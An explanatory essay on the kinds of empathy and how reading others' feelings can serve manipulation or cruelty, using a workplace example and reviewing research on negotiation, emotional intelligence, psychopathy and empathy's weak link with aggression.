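# Empathy as an instrument of manipulation and cruelty

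## What "empathy" means and which parts of it can be misused

Empathy usually refers to a group of abilities and reactions through which people understand what others think and feel, share those feelings, and come to care how others fare. According to the philosopher Karsten Stueber's *Empathy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"); David Hume and Adam Smith had earlier discussed much the same phenomena under the name of sympathy. Most research has treated empathy as a source of kindness, but it can also help people exploit and hurt one another, and whether it does depends largely on which part of empathy is involved.

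Suppose Paul and Nora work for a company that has announced job cuts. Paul notices that Nora has stopped taking lunch breaks. Over coffee she tells him that she is terrified of losing her job, and lets slip that she once sent a client the wrong figures. Paul could use the same knowledge to comfort her, to blackmail her by threatening to tell their manager about the figures unless she takes over his weekend shifts, or to feed her fear and enjoy it.

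### The kinds of empathy

Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, lists eight distinct psychological states that researchers have called empathy. He attributes part of the confusion to researchers trying to answer two separate questions: how one person can know what another is thinking and feeling, and what leads one person to respond with care to another's suffering. A blackmailer needs only to know what the victim is thinking and feeling. Five terms are enough to distinguish the relevant states.

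Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it. Paul uses it when he takes the missed lunches as a sign of fear. He may rely on general knowledge of how people react to job cuts, imagine how Nora, with her particular worries, sees things, or imagine how he would feel in her place. Batson insists on separating the last two, which can give different results. If Paul has savings and Nora has none, imagining himself in her place may lead him to expect mild annoyance when she feels dread. Stueber wonders whether "cognitive empathy" is a misleading term, since writers often apply it to any knowledge of another's mind, whatever its source. This loose usage does no harm in the study of manipulation, because a manipulator can exploit such knowledge however he got it.

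Affective empathy means feeling something like what another person feels because she feels it. Paul's stomach tightens as Nora talks. Philosophers usually add that he must know the fear is hers. Otherwise he has only caught her mood, as people catch panic in a crowd, and he may go back to his desk worrying about his own job without knowing why.

Empathic concern is wanting another person to do well because of what she is going through. The two people need not feel the same emotion. Paul feels sorry for Nora, while she feels frightened. Batson points out that Paul can also feel concern while misunderstanding Nora, though help based on a misunderstanding is likely to go wrong. How concern relates to shared feeling is an empirical question. Stueber calls the link contingent, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough for concern, and people in the helping professions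 who share a great deal of other people's misery sometimes stop being able to care about it.

Personal distress is a person's own discomfort at someone else's suffering. Helping relieves it, but so does looking away. Nora's tears make Paul uneasy, so he makes up an urgent call and leaves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* includes a reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan in which the priest and the Levite cross the road because the beaten man's suffering overwhelms them. There is also some evidence that the difference between distress and sympathy matters in practice. Batson cites a study by Milner, Halsey and Fultz in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at an infant's crying, while low-risk parents reported more sympathy and compassion.

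Displayed empathy consists of words or behaviour that convey understanding and care, whether or not they are sincere. For example, Paul says "that must be awful" and puts a hand on Nora's shoulder. Some writers on medicine and therapy treat the display as part of empathy itself. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) quotes the maxim that "Empathy is not empathy if it is not communicated", which is reasonable, since a patient can hardly feel understood by a doctor who gives no sign of understanding. But the display is also the only part of Paul's empathy that Nora can observe, and because it leads her to confide in him, he can have a reason to fake it.

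### What empathy changes in a decision

A simple model separates knowing about Nora from caring about her. Suppose that Paul picks whichever action maximises

G + a × W

where G is his own gain, W is his estimate of the action's effect on Nora's welfare, and a is the weight he gives to her welfare. If a is positive, he has some concern for her. If it is zero, he is indifferent. If it is negative he is a sadist in the relevant sense, and her losses count for him as gains. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the choice moves as a changes.

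| Paul's action | G | W | Score if a = 1 | Score if a = 0.2 | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort her | −1 | 4 | **3** | −0.2 | −1 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail her over the shifts | 3 | −6 | −3 | **1.8** | **3** | 9 |
| Tell her, falsely, that she is on the list | −1 | −12 | −13 | −3.4 | −1 | **11** |

The Paul who gives Nora's welfare full weight comforts her, and the indifferent Paul blackmails her. The sadistic Paul gives up his free weekends to tell her a lie that gains him nothing else, because he values her fear more than the shifts. The column for a = 0.2 is perhaps the most instructive, because this Paul cares a little about Nora and blackmails her anyway. With these numbers, blackmail remains his best option until a reaches 0.4. Concern therefore prevents exploitation only if it outweighs the gain.

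Cognitive empathy makes the entries in the table more accurate without necessarily changing a. A caring Paul who reads Nora well will comfort her in a way that actually helps, while a sadistic Paul can use the same skill to find the lie that frightens her most. For an indifferent Paul, a is zero and W drops out of the calculation, so he has no use for knowledge of Nora's welfare as such, but he can still use knowledge of how she will react. The 3 in the blackmail row is there only because Nora is frightened enough to give in. If Paul had misread her, he might have got a complaint to the manager instead of his weekends. Reading a person well therefore improves the estimate of G as well as that of W.

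Empathic concern is, more or less by definition, a positive value of a. Personal distress belongs in G because it is unpleasant for Paul, and he will get rid of it in whichever way is easiest. The role of affective empathy is disputed. Optimists think that feeling Nora's fear makes it matter to Paul, which raises a. Sceptics think the shared fear may only tell Paul how bad things are for her, or leave him with an unpleasant feeling of his own. The argument over whether empathy makes people good is largely about whether, how often and towards whom it makes a greater than zero.

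The model is crude. A person's a differs from one target to the next and can shift within a conversation. The formula also leaves out rules. Paul may refrain from blackmail because he thinks it is wrong, even if he doesn't care about Nora at all.

### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses their judgement, usually in a way hidden from them. It is defined by how the influence works, so it doesn't have to leave the person worse off. If Paul shows Nora the company's published criteria for the cuts and she decides to update her CV, he has influenced her through her judgement. If he falsely hints that the manager now likes her less, so that she will rely on him as an ally and do him favours, he has manipulated her. Manipulation can even raise W. Paul would still be manipulating Nora if he used the same false hints to scare her into applying for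 a better job, even if she got it and was happier there.

Blackmail is a borderline case under this definition, because it exploits Nora's fear openly and many people would sooner call it coercion. The word "weakness" is also vague. Nora's fear of losing her job may be sensible, and an employer who truthfully warns her that cuts are coming appeals to it without manipulating her. The fear becomes a weakness in the relevant sense when someone uses it to get her to do things it gives her no good reason to do, or stirs it up beyond what the facts support. Reasonable people will disagree about particular cases, and these borderline cases will matter more for systems that persuade at scale than for Paul.

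### How psychologists measure empathy

Much of what psychologists know about empathy comes from questionnaires. One of the most widely used is Mark Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index, in which people rate how well 28 statements describe them. Seven statements each measure perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress and "fantasy", the tendency to imagine oneself into stories. Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page includes the items "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me", for concern, and "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me", for personal distress. The index is especially useful because it scores the four separately, although none of them isolates affective empathy in the sense of catching another person's feeling.

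Other questionnaires were designed less carefully. Simon Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright developed the Empathy Quotient during research on autism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measuring Empathy*, which surveys these questionnaires, Stueber complains that it does not sufficiently separate affective empathy from concern and personal distress. Robert Hogan's 1969 scale is worse. Hogan wanted to measure cognitive empathy, and he kept the items from existing personality tests that people with high and low empathy answered differently, including "I prefer a shower to a tub bath".

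Emotion-recognition tests have right and wrong answers. One example is the Multifaceted Empathy Test, whose Chinese version appears in *Impaired Cognitive Empathy in Outpatients with Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain*. People look at 40 pictures of others in various emotional states and choose which of four words best fits each one. They then rate from 0 to 9 how aroused the picture makes them feel and how concerned they are for the person in it. Only the word choice tests a skill, because the ratings are self-reported.

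Accuracy at inferring specific thoughts is harder to test, and an early attempt failed. In 1949 Dymond asked pairs of people to rate themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence, and to guess each other's answers. Lee Cronbach objected that a person could score well with no insight into the partner, by applying a stereotype that happened to be true or because both of them tended to tick the middle of the scale. William Ickes later found a better method, which Stueber describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*. Ickes films two people interacting, for instance in a waiting room. Each then watches the film and writes down their own thoughts and feelings and their guesses at the other's. Independent raters score how closely the guesses match what the other person reported. Typical accuracy is between 25 and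 35 per cent.

That is low, and it is a reason to doubt that manipulators are mind-readers. Hall and Schmid Mast's *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* compared people who had the full video with others who had only the sound, the transcript or the silent video, and found that words contributed most to accuracy. Paul learned more from what Nora told him over coffee than he could have from her face.

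Displayed empathy must instead be judged by the person receiving it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people read relationship advice written by humans or by the language model GPT-4 and rate, on a five-point scale, whether the author seemed to detect the advisee's emotional state, share it, and be motivated to engage. Readers rated the model's texts higher for detection (4.08 against 3.56) and motivation (4.23 against 3.92), with no reliable difference for shared feeling. These ratings measure readers' impressions of a text and don't show what, if anything, its author felt.

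### Why self-report is a poor guide to skill

People who describe themselves as perceptive do only slightly better than others on tests of perceptiveness. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-reported cognitive empathy explains about 1 per cent of the variance in performance on behavioural tests, a correlation of roughly 0.1. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 53 of every hundred people whose self-ratings are above average will also perform above average, against 50 by chance. Self-reported affective empathy predicted performance at least as well as self-reported cognitive empathy.

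Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, looked for stronger links between particular questionnaires and particular skills that the average might hide. Their three studies, with 2,376 participants, measured perspective taking, catching positive emotions and catching negative emotions separately. They found little evidence that any of these was associated with recognising emotions, inferring mental states or sharing feelings. How easily people recognised and understood their own emotions was a better predictor of these skills. The link between self-reported empathy and social skill is probably not zero, though. Three studies in *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* found a small but robust association of 0.12 between cognitive empathy and skill at labelling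 natural facial expressions, after controlling for other predictors.

One of the two main explanations is that people know little about their own empathic ability, as Ickes and later Davis and Linda Kraus suspected. This is plausible, since people seldom find out whether they have read someone correctly. The other is that the questionnaires and the tests measure different things. A questionnaire statement about trying to see a friend's point of view describes a habit or a willingness, which a person can have without being good at it. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, take self-reported empathy to reflect the motivation to empathise, not the skill. The review *Measures of empathy and compassion* leaves both possibilities open, and both could be true.

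The difference matters a great deal for research on people who exploit others. The fourteen studies in Shukla and Upadhyay's meta-analysis of the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in the general population) measured empathy with questionnaires, most often the Empathy Quotient. A low score for cognitive empathy may come from someone who reads people badly, or equally from someone who reads them well when there is something to gain and otherwise does not bother. A high score may reflect talent or only a flattering opinion of oneself. This also applies to the so-called dark empaths, who combine dark traits with high reported empathy. In the terms of the model, the questionnaires reveal little about how accurately a person estimates W. Their concern items come closer to measuring a, but anyone who wants to look kind can see which answer to give.

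## How reading another person's feelings gives power over them

To profit from knowing that Nora is frightened, Paul also has to pick her as a target, find the particular fear or wish that moves her, choose the right moment, and watch how she reacts so that he can press on or back off.

Suppose Paul again wants to get rid of his weekend shifts, without risking open blackmail. Of the colleagues who could take them, one already has another job offer and one plays tennis with the manager, so neither has much to fear and either might complain. He chooses Nora, who apologises for other people's mistakes and confides in nobody at work but him. He still needs to know what she fears, because someone worried about rent will fall for a different lie from someone worried about humiliation. He asks her over coffee, and she says she thinks the manager doubts her commitment. He waits until Thursday afternoon,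 when the manager has walked past her desk without greeting her, and then mentions that "they" are apparently noting who volunteers for weekends. If she goes quiet and asks who told him, he laughs it off as gossip. If she asks which weekends, he suggests two of his own shifts.

Some of this takes little empathy. Paul could have picked Nora using facts that anybody in the office knows, and he learned what she feared by asking. Timing and adjusting his approach depends more on reading her from moment to moment. If he can't tell a frightened silence from a suspicious one, he will push when he should back off, and once Nora suspects a trick, she will discount whatever he tells her next.

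Davis and Nichols (2016), in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, review two studies that bear on whether people who prey on others read them unusually well. Both used a standard test of emotional intelligence, which means skill at perceiving, understanding and regulating emotions in oneself and others. Puglia and colleagues gave the test to 56 men and found that sex offenders perceived emotions better than men in prison for other crimes. But the sex offenders were on average almost thirteen years older than those other prisoners, and they did not clearly outscore a control group of men about their own age. Vidal and colleagues tested 188 young men and found no significant link between psychopathy and emotional intelligence. Perceiving an emotion is also a different task from picking out a colleague who will not fight back.

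### What accurate reading is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a manipulator can gain by reading his target well. Paul has four ways of getting Nora to take the shifts. He can drop the false hint about volunteers, flatter her, remind her that he once covered for her, or complain that he is exhausted. The hint works on her 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, but Paul doesn't know which works best. If he chose at random, he would succeed 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if he could read Nora well enough to choose the hint.

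If he picks blindly, he succeeds (40 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 17.5 per cent of the time. If he reads her well enough to pick the right appeal 70 per cent of the time, he succeeds 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 per cent of the time. A perfect reader always drops the hint and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. More generally, if q is the probability that he picks the right appeal, his chance of success is

0.1 + 0.3 × q

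so every ten points of accuracy add three points of success. The 0.3 is the gap between the best appeal and the rest, and it sets the value of reading. Had the hint worked on Nora only 12 per cent of the time, a perfect reader would have done barely better than a blind one (12 per cent against 10.5). Skill at reading pays most against people who have one pronounced weakness, and it pays nothing against people whom all appeals move equally.

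Even if Paul reads Nora's feelings perfectly, he fails more often than not, and persistence can partly replace accurate reading. Suppose he can try a second, different appeal if the first fails, and that the failure doesn't put Nora on her guard.

| Paul's skill | Success with one attempt | Success with two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks blindly | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Picks the right appeal first 70% of the time, then guesses | 31% | 40.6% |
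| Always picks the right appeal first | 40% | 46% |

A blind manipulator with two attempts does slightly better than a good reader with one. This is presumably why some fraudsters need so little insight into their victims: a man who phones thousands of strangers loses nothing when one of them hangs up. Paul will have to see Nora every day, so he can't risk many failures. The table also shows how much the last step, reading the reaction, can help. If Paul picks his first appeal blindly but can tell from Nora's response which one he should have used, the right appeal is always among his two attempts, and he reaches 46 per cent, the same as the perfect reader.

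The same skill helps a helper just as much. Suppose that Ruth, another colleague, wants Nora to see a free employment adviser and has four honest ways of putting it, with the same odds. Reading Nora perfectly raises Ruth's chance of success from 17.5 to 40 per cent too. If seeing the adviser is a gain of 4 for Nora and working the weekend shifts is a loss of 6, reading her perfectly raises her expected gain from Ruth's efforts from 0.7 to 1.6, and her expected loss from Paul's from 1.05 to 2.4. Paul has more appeals to choose from because he can use lies that Ruth would refuse to tell, but Ruth has no purpose to hide and can simply ask Nora what would persuade her.

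### Perspective-taking in negotiations

Negotiation is a convenient way to test whether reading an opponent helps, because researchers can measure what each side gains. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies with business students. The studies contrasted perspective-taking, defined as considering the world from the other person's viewpoint, with empathy, defined as connecting with that person emotionally.

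In the first study, 70 students negotiated in pairs over the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need work afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A pair could therefore close the gap by adding a job to the deal, if they discovered this for themselves. Of the 35 pairs, 24 did. A week later the students filled in the perspective-taking and concern scales of Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking were more likely to have found the deal, and only the buyer's score seemed to matter. Higher concern went with a lower chance of finding it, though not significantly. The evidence is fragile, because the researchers fitted eight predictors to 35 pairs, only 11 of which had failed, and the result for perspective-taking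 is right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.050).

The second study is better because it assigned the buyers at random. It used the same exercise with 152 students. One group of buyers was told only to focus on their own role, a second to understand what the seller was feeling, and a third to understand what the seller was thinking and what interests lay behind the sale. These groups reached a deal 39, 54 and 76 per cent of the time respectively. The buyers who focused on thoughts did clearly better than the control group, but the difference between thoughts and feelings was not significant (p = 0.089). Sellers were happiest with their treatment when the buyer had focused on their feelings, rating it 6.3 on a seven-point scale, against 5.7 when the buyer had focused on their thoughts and 5.0 in the control group.

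The third study comes closest to addressing exploitation because it shows what each negotiator got. In 73 pairs, a recruiter and a job candidate bargained over eight issues that were worth different numbers of points to each of them. A pair could reach a joint total of 13,200 points if each side conceded on the issues that mattered less to it.

| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint total |
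|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Imagine what the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Imagine what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Recruiters who tried to think like the candidate earned 705 points more than the controls, but their candidates also earned 484 more. They had mostly found better trades, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. The recruiters' gain is also less secure than the study's summary suggests, because it is less than a third of the standard deviation within each group, and the significance test adjusts for the candidate's score, which the instructions also changed. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings earned the least, 423 points less than the controls (not a significant difference), while their candidates earned 1,173 more than the controls' candidates.

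Galinsky and colleagues extrapolate from these figures that a negotiator would do best by taking the perspective of an opponent who already empathizes with him. They did not test this pairing, but Paul's relationship with Nora resembles it. She likes him and worries about his tiredness, so she gives in more easily, and he knows which points to press her on.

The contrast between head and heart is less clean than the title suggests. The questionnaire in the first study measured empathic concern, but the instructions in the other two told people to imagine what the opponent was feeling, which is a form of cognitive empathy and need not produce shared feeling or concern. The experiments probably show that thinking about interests helps in a negotiation over interests. A follow-up by Gilin, Maddux, Carpenter and Galinsky included a war game in which players decided each round whether to disarm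 or attack, according to Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder*. The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* reports the researchers' conclusion that perspective-taking works better when success depends on understanding an opponent's strategic intent. Three of those four researchers had also worked on the earlier paper, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

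None of the negotiation studies checked whether the buyers and recruiters had guessed their opponents' minds correctly. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) points out that very few experiments had tested whether trying to take another person's perspective leads people to understand it accurately. Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 of their own and concluded that people who want an accurate understanding have to get the other person's perspective from them rather than imagine it. If they are right, Paul's advantage is that Nora talks to him, and a more intuitive colleague she never confided in would know less about what frightens her.

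### Perspective-taking that makes people more selfish

Considering someone else's point of view can also lead to harm without giving any insight into them. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) starts from the observation that members of a group tend to believe they deserve more than their fair share, and reports experiments in which people divided a scarce resource. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half the participants stated how much it would be fair for them to take, while the other half first thought about what would be fair for the others and then wrote down a fair amount for each party. The second group named a smaller share as fair for themselves than the first group did, but then took more.

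Thinking about how others see a competitive situation can make people take more for themselves, an effect researchers call reactive egoism. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) attribute it to cynicism. People who consider their competitors' views also start to predict what those competitors will do, expect them to be greedy, and grab more so as not to lose out. Suppose Paul and a colleague, Tom, can both draw on a small overtime budget. If Paul doesn't think about Tom, he takes what he considers his due. If he imagines Tom wanting the same money, he accepts that Tom has a fair claim to half of it, but takes two thirds before Tom can.

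Pierce and colleagues (2013) similarly argue that perspective-taking amplifies existing relationships, strengthening generous impulses between people who cooperate and suspicion between people who compete. In one experiment, recounted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, then attempted four anagrams. Two had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than two was lying. Among participants in the perspective-taking condition, those who had recalled a competitor were more likely to lie. The researchers suspect that these participants lied to protect themselves, and advise competitors to keep some psychological distance.

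This is odd evidence for exploitation, though, because the participants who overstated their score were deceiving the experimenters, and the competitor they had in mind lost nothing. If the effect is real, thinking about a rival makes people more dishonest in general, perhaps because it leads them to expect others to cheat. In the terms of the earlier model, both sets of experiments concern a, the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare, and what he expects others to do, but not how accurately he estimates W. Someone who reads others inaccurately could be just as prone to reactive egoism as someone who reads them accurately, or more so if he tends to imagine the worst.

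### Emotional skill in people with bad intentions

The calculation with the four appeals implies that skill should make well-meaning people more helpful and ill-meaning people more harmful. Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) tested both predictions in *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence*. They measured how well people knew which strategy would change a feeling in a given situation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, participants in the first study reported how central kindness and compassion were to their identity, then chose how many points to take from a common pool. Taking more improved a person's own chance in a lottery, but if everybody took the maximum there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity behaved more generously, especially if they knew how to regulate emotions.

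The second study had 252 participants, 73 per cent of them women. According to Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014), they were university employees. They filled in a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, a cynical and calculating attitude to other people, with items such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble". They also took a test of how much they knew about regulating emotions, and reported whether they had done things like publicly embarrassing someone at work. Machiavellian employees reported treating their colleagues worse, and the link was stronger among those who scored well on the test. Davis and Nichols report in one place that emotion-regulation knowledge on its own went with less bad behaviour, and in another that the two had no direct relation.

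Côté said, "Emotional intelligence is not character," and the two studies together support him. The test had right and better answers, which makes this work stronger than most research on the subject. The outcome measure is weaker, because the employees reported their own misdeeds, and embarrassing a colleague in public is unkind but not necessarily manipulative. Humiliating someone in a meeting also takes little emotional skill, so it is not obvious how the knowledge helped. Skilled people may choose remarks that hurt more, or they may just be better at noticing, and therefore reporting, that they hurt someone.

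*The Relationship between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Interaction with Ostracized Others' Retaliation* (Nozaki and Koyasu, 2013) tested this idea in a laboratory experiment on revenge. Eighty students played an online ball-tossing game with three other players, whom a computer in fact controlled. For half of the students, two of the players soon stopped throwing the ball to the student and the third player. In a bargaining game that followed, one of the two who had excluded them offered this fellow victim 400 of 1,000 points. The victim provisionally rejected the offer, which would leave both sides with nothing, and the student advised whether to stand by the rejection or accept.

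Among students with little wish to retaliate, each extra point on a scale of self-rated skill with other people's emotions raised the odds of advising acceptance by about 17 per cent, but among students who wanted revenge it cut those odds by about 27 per cent. Scientific American's *Using empathy to use people* presents this as emotionally intelligent people getting someone else to do their costly dirty work.

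That is a generous reading of the data. The students' advice could not change the mind of a computer program, and advising rejection meant endorsing what the victim had already chosen, so the experiment measured which way students tried to influence the victim, not whether they could succeed. They also gave the advice openly. The students rated their own emotional intelligence, and such ratings correlate with tests at only 0.1, which suggests they are a poor measure of skill. The researchers had first tested whether emotionally intelligent people generally calm others down and found no evidence that they did. The reversal appeared in a second analysis, limited to the 40 excluded students. And since the students reported their wish for revenge after the game, some may have inferred it from the advice they had just given, and those who consider themselves emotionally perceptive may just describe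 their motives more consistently.

### Are manipulators skilled?

Emotional skill does not seem to be the main thing that makes someone a manipulator. Austin, Farrelly and colleagues (2007), in *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation*, studied two samples, of 199 and 341 people. They wrote a questionnaire about manipulating other people's feelings, because existing measures of emotional intelligence did not cover it. Machiavellian people reported more manipulation but scored lower on emotional intelligence, both in questionnaires and on a test. Manipulation itself had no significant relation to emotional intelligence.

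Later results are mixed. Grieve and Mahar, whose work Davis and Nichols summarise, found a correlation of 0.29 between emotional intelligence and manipulation, but only 0.07 among women. *The dark side of emotional intelligence* (Hyde, Grieve and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 765 employees, found that higher emotional intelligence went with disingenuous manipulation only in women. Because the sex difference reversed between the two studies, it is safest to treat neither difference as reliable.

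Austin and colleagues found that the questionnaire's items fell into three groups. *Individual differences in manipulation*, a follow-up at Edinburgh, found that the scale agreed with another measure of manipulation tactics and gave stable scores over time, but it found a single factor instead of the three groups. Some of the items also concern whether people think they can manipulate others, which is different from whether they do. Hyde and Grieve (2014), in *Able and willing*, therefore took ten of the items, added versions reworded to be about willingness, and gave both to 234 people. This separates perceived ability from willingness, which earlier work had not done, but it still relies on people's opinion of their own abilities.

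However, people with the exploitative side of narcissism did better on at least one test with right answers. Scientific American describes this study, in which Konrath and colleagues asked people to judge emotions from pictures of eyes. Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, also found that narcissism tends to go with slightly higher cognitive empathy, although they doubt how truthfully narcissists answer questionnaires. They found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy had mostly negative correlations with cognitive empathy, and suggest that people with these traits rely on methods like intimidation and seduction, which need less understanding of the victim.

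Davis and Nichols reviewed 34 studies and concluded that emotional intelligence contributes to manipulation indirectly, in combination with other traits. They included only studies with statistically significant results and excluded 14 that mentioned a harmful effect without finding a significant one. The review can therefore support the claim that people sometimes use emotional skill for bad ends, but it gives a skewed picture of how often they do.

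Two of the studies they include suggest that emotional sensitivity may matter on the victim's side as well. Porter and colleagues tested 100 people and found that those who rated themselves as emotionally perceptive and expressive could fake emotions more convincingly and for longer, though they were no better at hiding what they really felt. In a study of 116 people, Baker and colleagues found that those with the same kind of self-rating were overconfident about spotting lies and became more emotionally involved with the liars. Nora may be good at sensing that Paul is tired and unhappy, and therefore more inclined to believe him about the manager's list.

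## Why sharing another's distress does not always prevent harm

Paul has so far treated Nora's fear as information. Most people would expect it to upset him too. If it hurts him to watch her cry, he has a motive not to make her cry. Psychologists have a detailed theory of how this could work, but they have also found that people who score high on empathy are only slightly less aggressive than everyone else.

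### How a victim's distress can stop an attack

In some social species, an attacker stops attacking when its opponent makes a gesture of submission. From this, the psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a similar reflex, the violence inhibition mechanism, which responds to signs of distress such as a sad or frightened face. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* divides this reflex into two stages, in which the attacker perceives the distress and then stops moving, and cites evidence that a sad face can end children's aggression.

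Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, explains how the reaction to a victim's distress could prevent the next attack, as well as stop one after the victim is already in tears. Suppose a boy hits a girl to get her toy, and she cries. He finds her crying unpleasant without having to learn to, as he would a sudden loud noise, and his brain links the unpleasantness to what he has just done. After enough episodes, the idea of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself, and he holds back before anybody cries. Blair places this learning in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps people and animals learn what to fear. He thinks a parent's slap teaches the lesson less well than the victim's distress, which is present every time. The slap comes late, comes only when the parent is around, and leads the child to associate pain with the parent instead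 of with hitting.

Blair's main evidence comes from psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse, superficial charm and poor self-control. People with psychopathy show weaker bodily reactions to sad and frightened faces, and as children they have trouble recognising such faces. From about the age of three and a half, most children distinguish acts that hurt someone from acts that merely break a convention, such as talking in class. They do so most clearly when they imagine that no rule exists, judging that talking in class would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies are least likely to draw the distinction in that case. Blair also cites a study in which parenting that encouraged empathy was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional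 deficits of psychopathy.

These findings fit the theory, but most compare groups of people who differ in many ways, and few show a victim's distress stopping an attack. The mechanism also requires less than the word "empathy" suggests. The boy only has to find the girl's crying unpleasant, without feeling her sadness or caring what happens to her. That reaction is closer to personal distress than to empathic concern, and he could also end it by walking away.

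### Helping when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson designed experiments to tell these two motives apart. In one, which he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine receive what the students believed were electric shocks while she tried to memorise numbers. After two rounds, Elaine explained that a childhood accident had left her especially sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, half of the students had to watch the remaining rounds, while the other half could leave. The researchers also told half of each group that Elaine's values and interests were much like the student's own, to make them feel more concern for her.

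| | Student could leave | Student had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine like the student | 91% helped | 82% helped |

When Elaine was unlike them, most students helped only if refusing meant watching her suffer. This is how people behave if they mainly want to end their own discomfort. When she was like them, nearly all helped even though they could have left, which suggests they wanted her to be spared.

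Each cell of the table contains only eleven people, so 18 per cent is two students. Similarity may also have had effects other than raising concern, such as leading students to see Elaine's pain as partly their own. The experiment tested whether students would help, and none of them stood to gain from Elaine's shocks. A blackmailer gains from his victim's fear, so concern strong enough to make someone help may not be strong enough to stop him from harming.

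### The weak link between empathy and aggression

Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, combined 106 results from published and unpublished studies of adults, including students and criminals. The correlation between empathy and aggression was −0.11 overall, −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. The weak relation surprised them because many treatments for aggressive offenders try to build empathy.

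A correlation of −0.11 is too weak to identify dangerous people. It is about as weak as the correlation between people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy and their scores on tests of it.

Empathy can usefully restrain people even when its correlation with harm is small, because it can only restrain those who have a motive to hurt someone. Suppose that one person in ten has a serious motive to hurt somebody, and that 60 per cent of these people do so if they are low in empathy but only 30 per cent if they are high. Then 6 per cent of people with low empathy and 3 per cent of people with high empathy hurt someone. Empathy has halved the rate of harm, yet if the two groups are equally large the correlation is only about −0.07. This argument works better for serious violence than for sneering and shouting, because almost everyone has some occasion to sneer or shout.

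Another reply is that the questionnaires may measure empathy poorly, which would weaken the observed correlation. Vachon and colleagues themselves complain that research relies on a handful of self-report measures. If questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.5 with people's real empathy, a true correlation of −0.22 would show up as −0.11. But self-report can also make the correlation look stronger. When people rate both their own empathy and their own aggression, anyone who wants to look good will claim more empathy and less aggression, which creates a negative correlation even if empathy restrains nobody. The true correlation could therefore be stronger or weaker than the measured one.

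Vachon and Lynam later blamed the range of the scales, which ran from indifference to empathy and left out scorn and pleasure in others' pain. In the earlier model's terms, such scales measure *a* only from zero upwards, so a sadist and a merely cold person get the same score. They wrote a questionnaire that also covers negative values, and found moderate to strong associations between its emotional scales and aggression. The stronger association may be partly a matter of definition, since people who say they enjoy hurting others are nearly describing themselves as aggressive.

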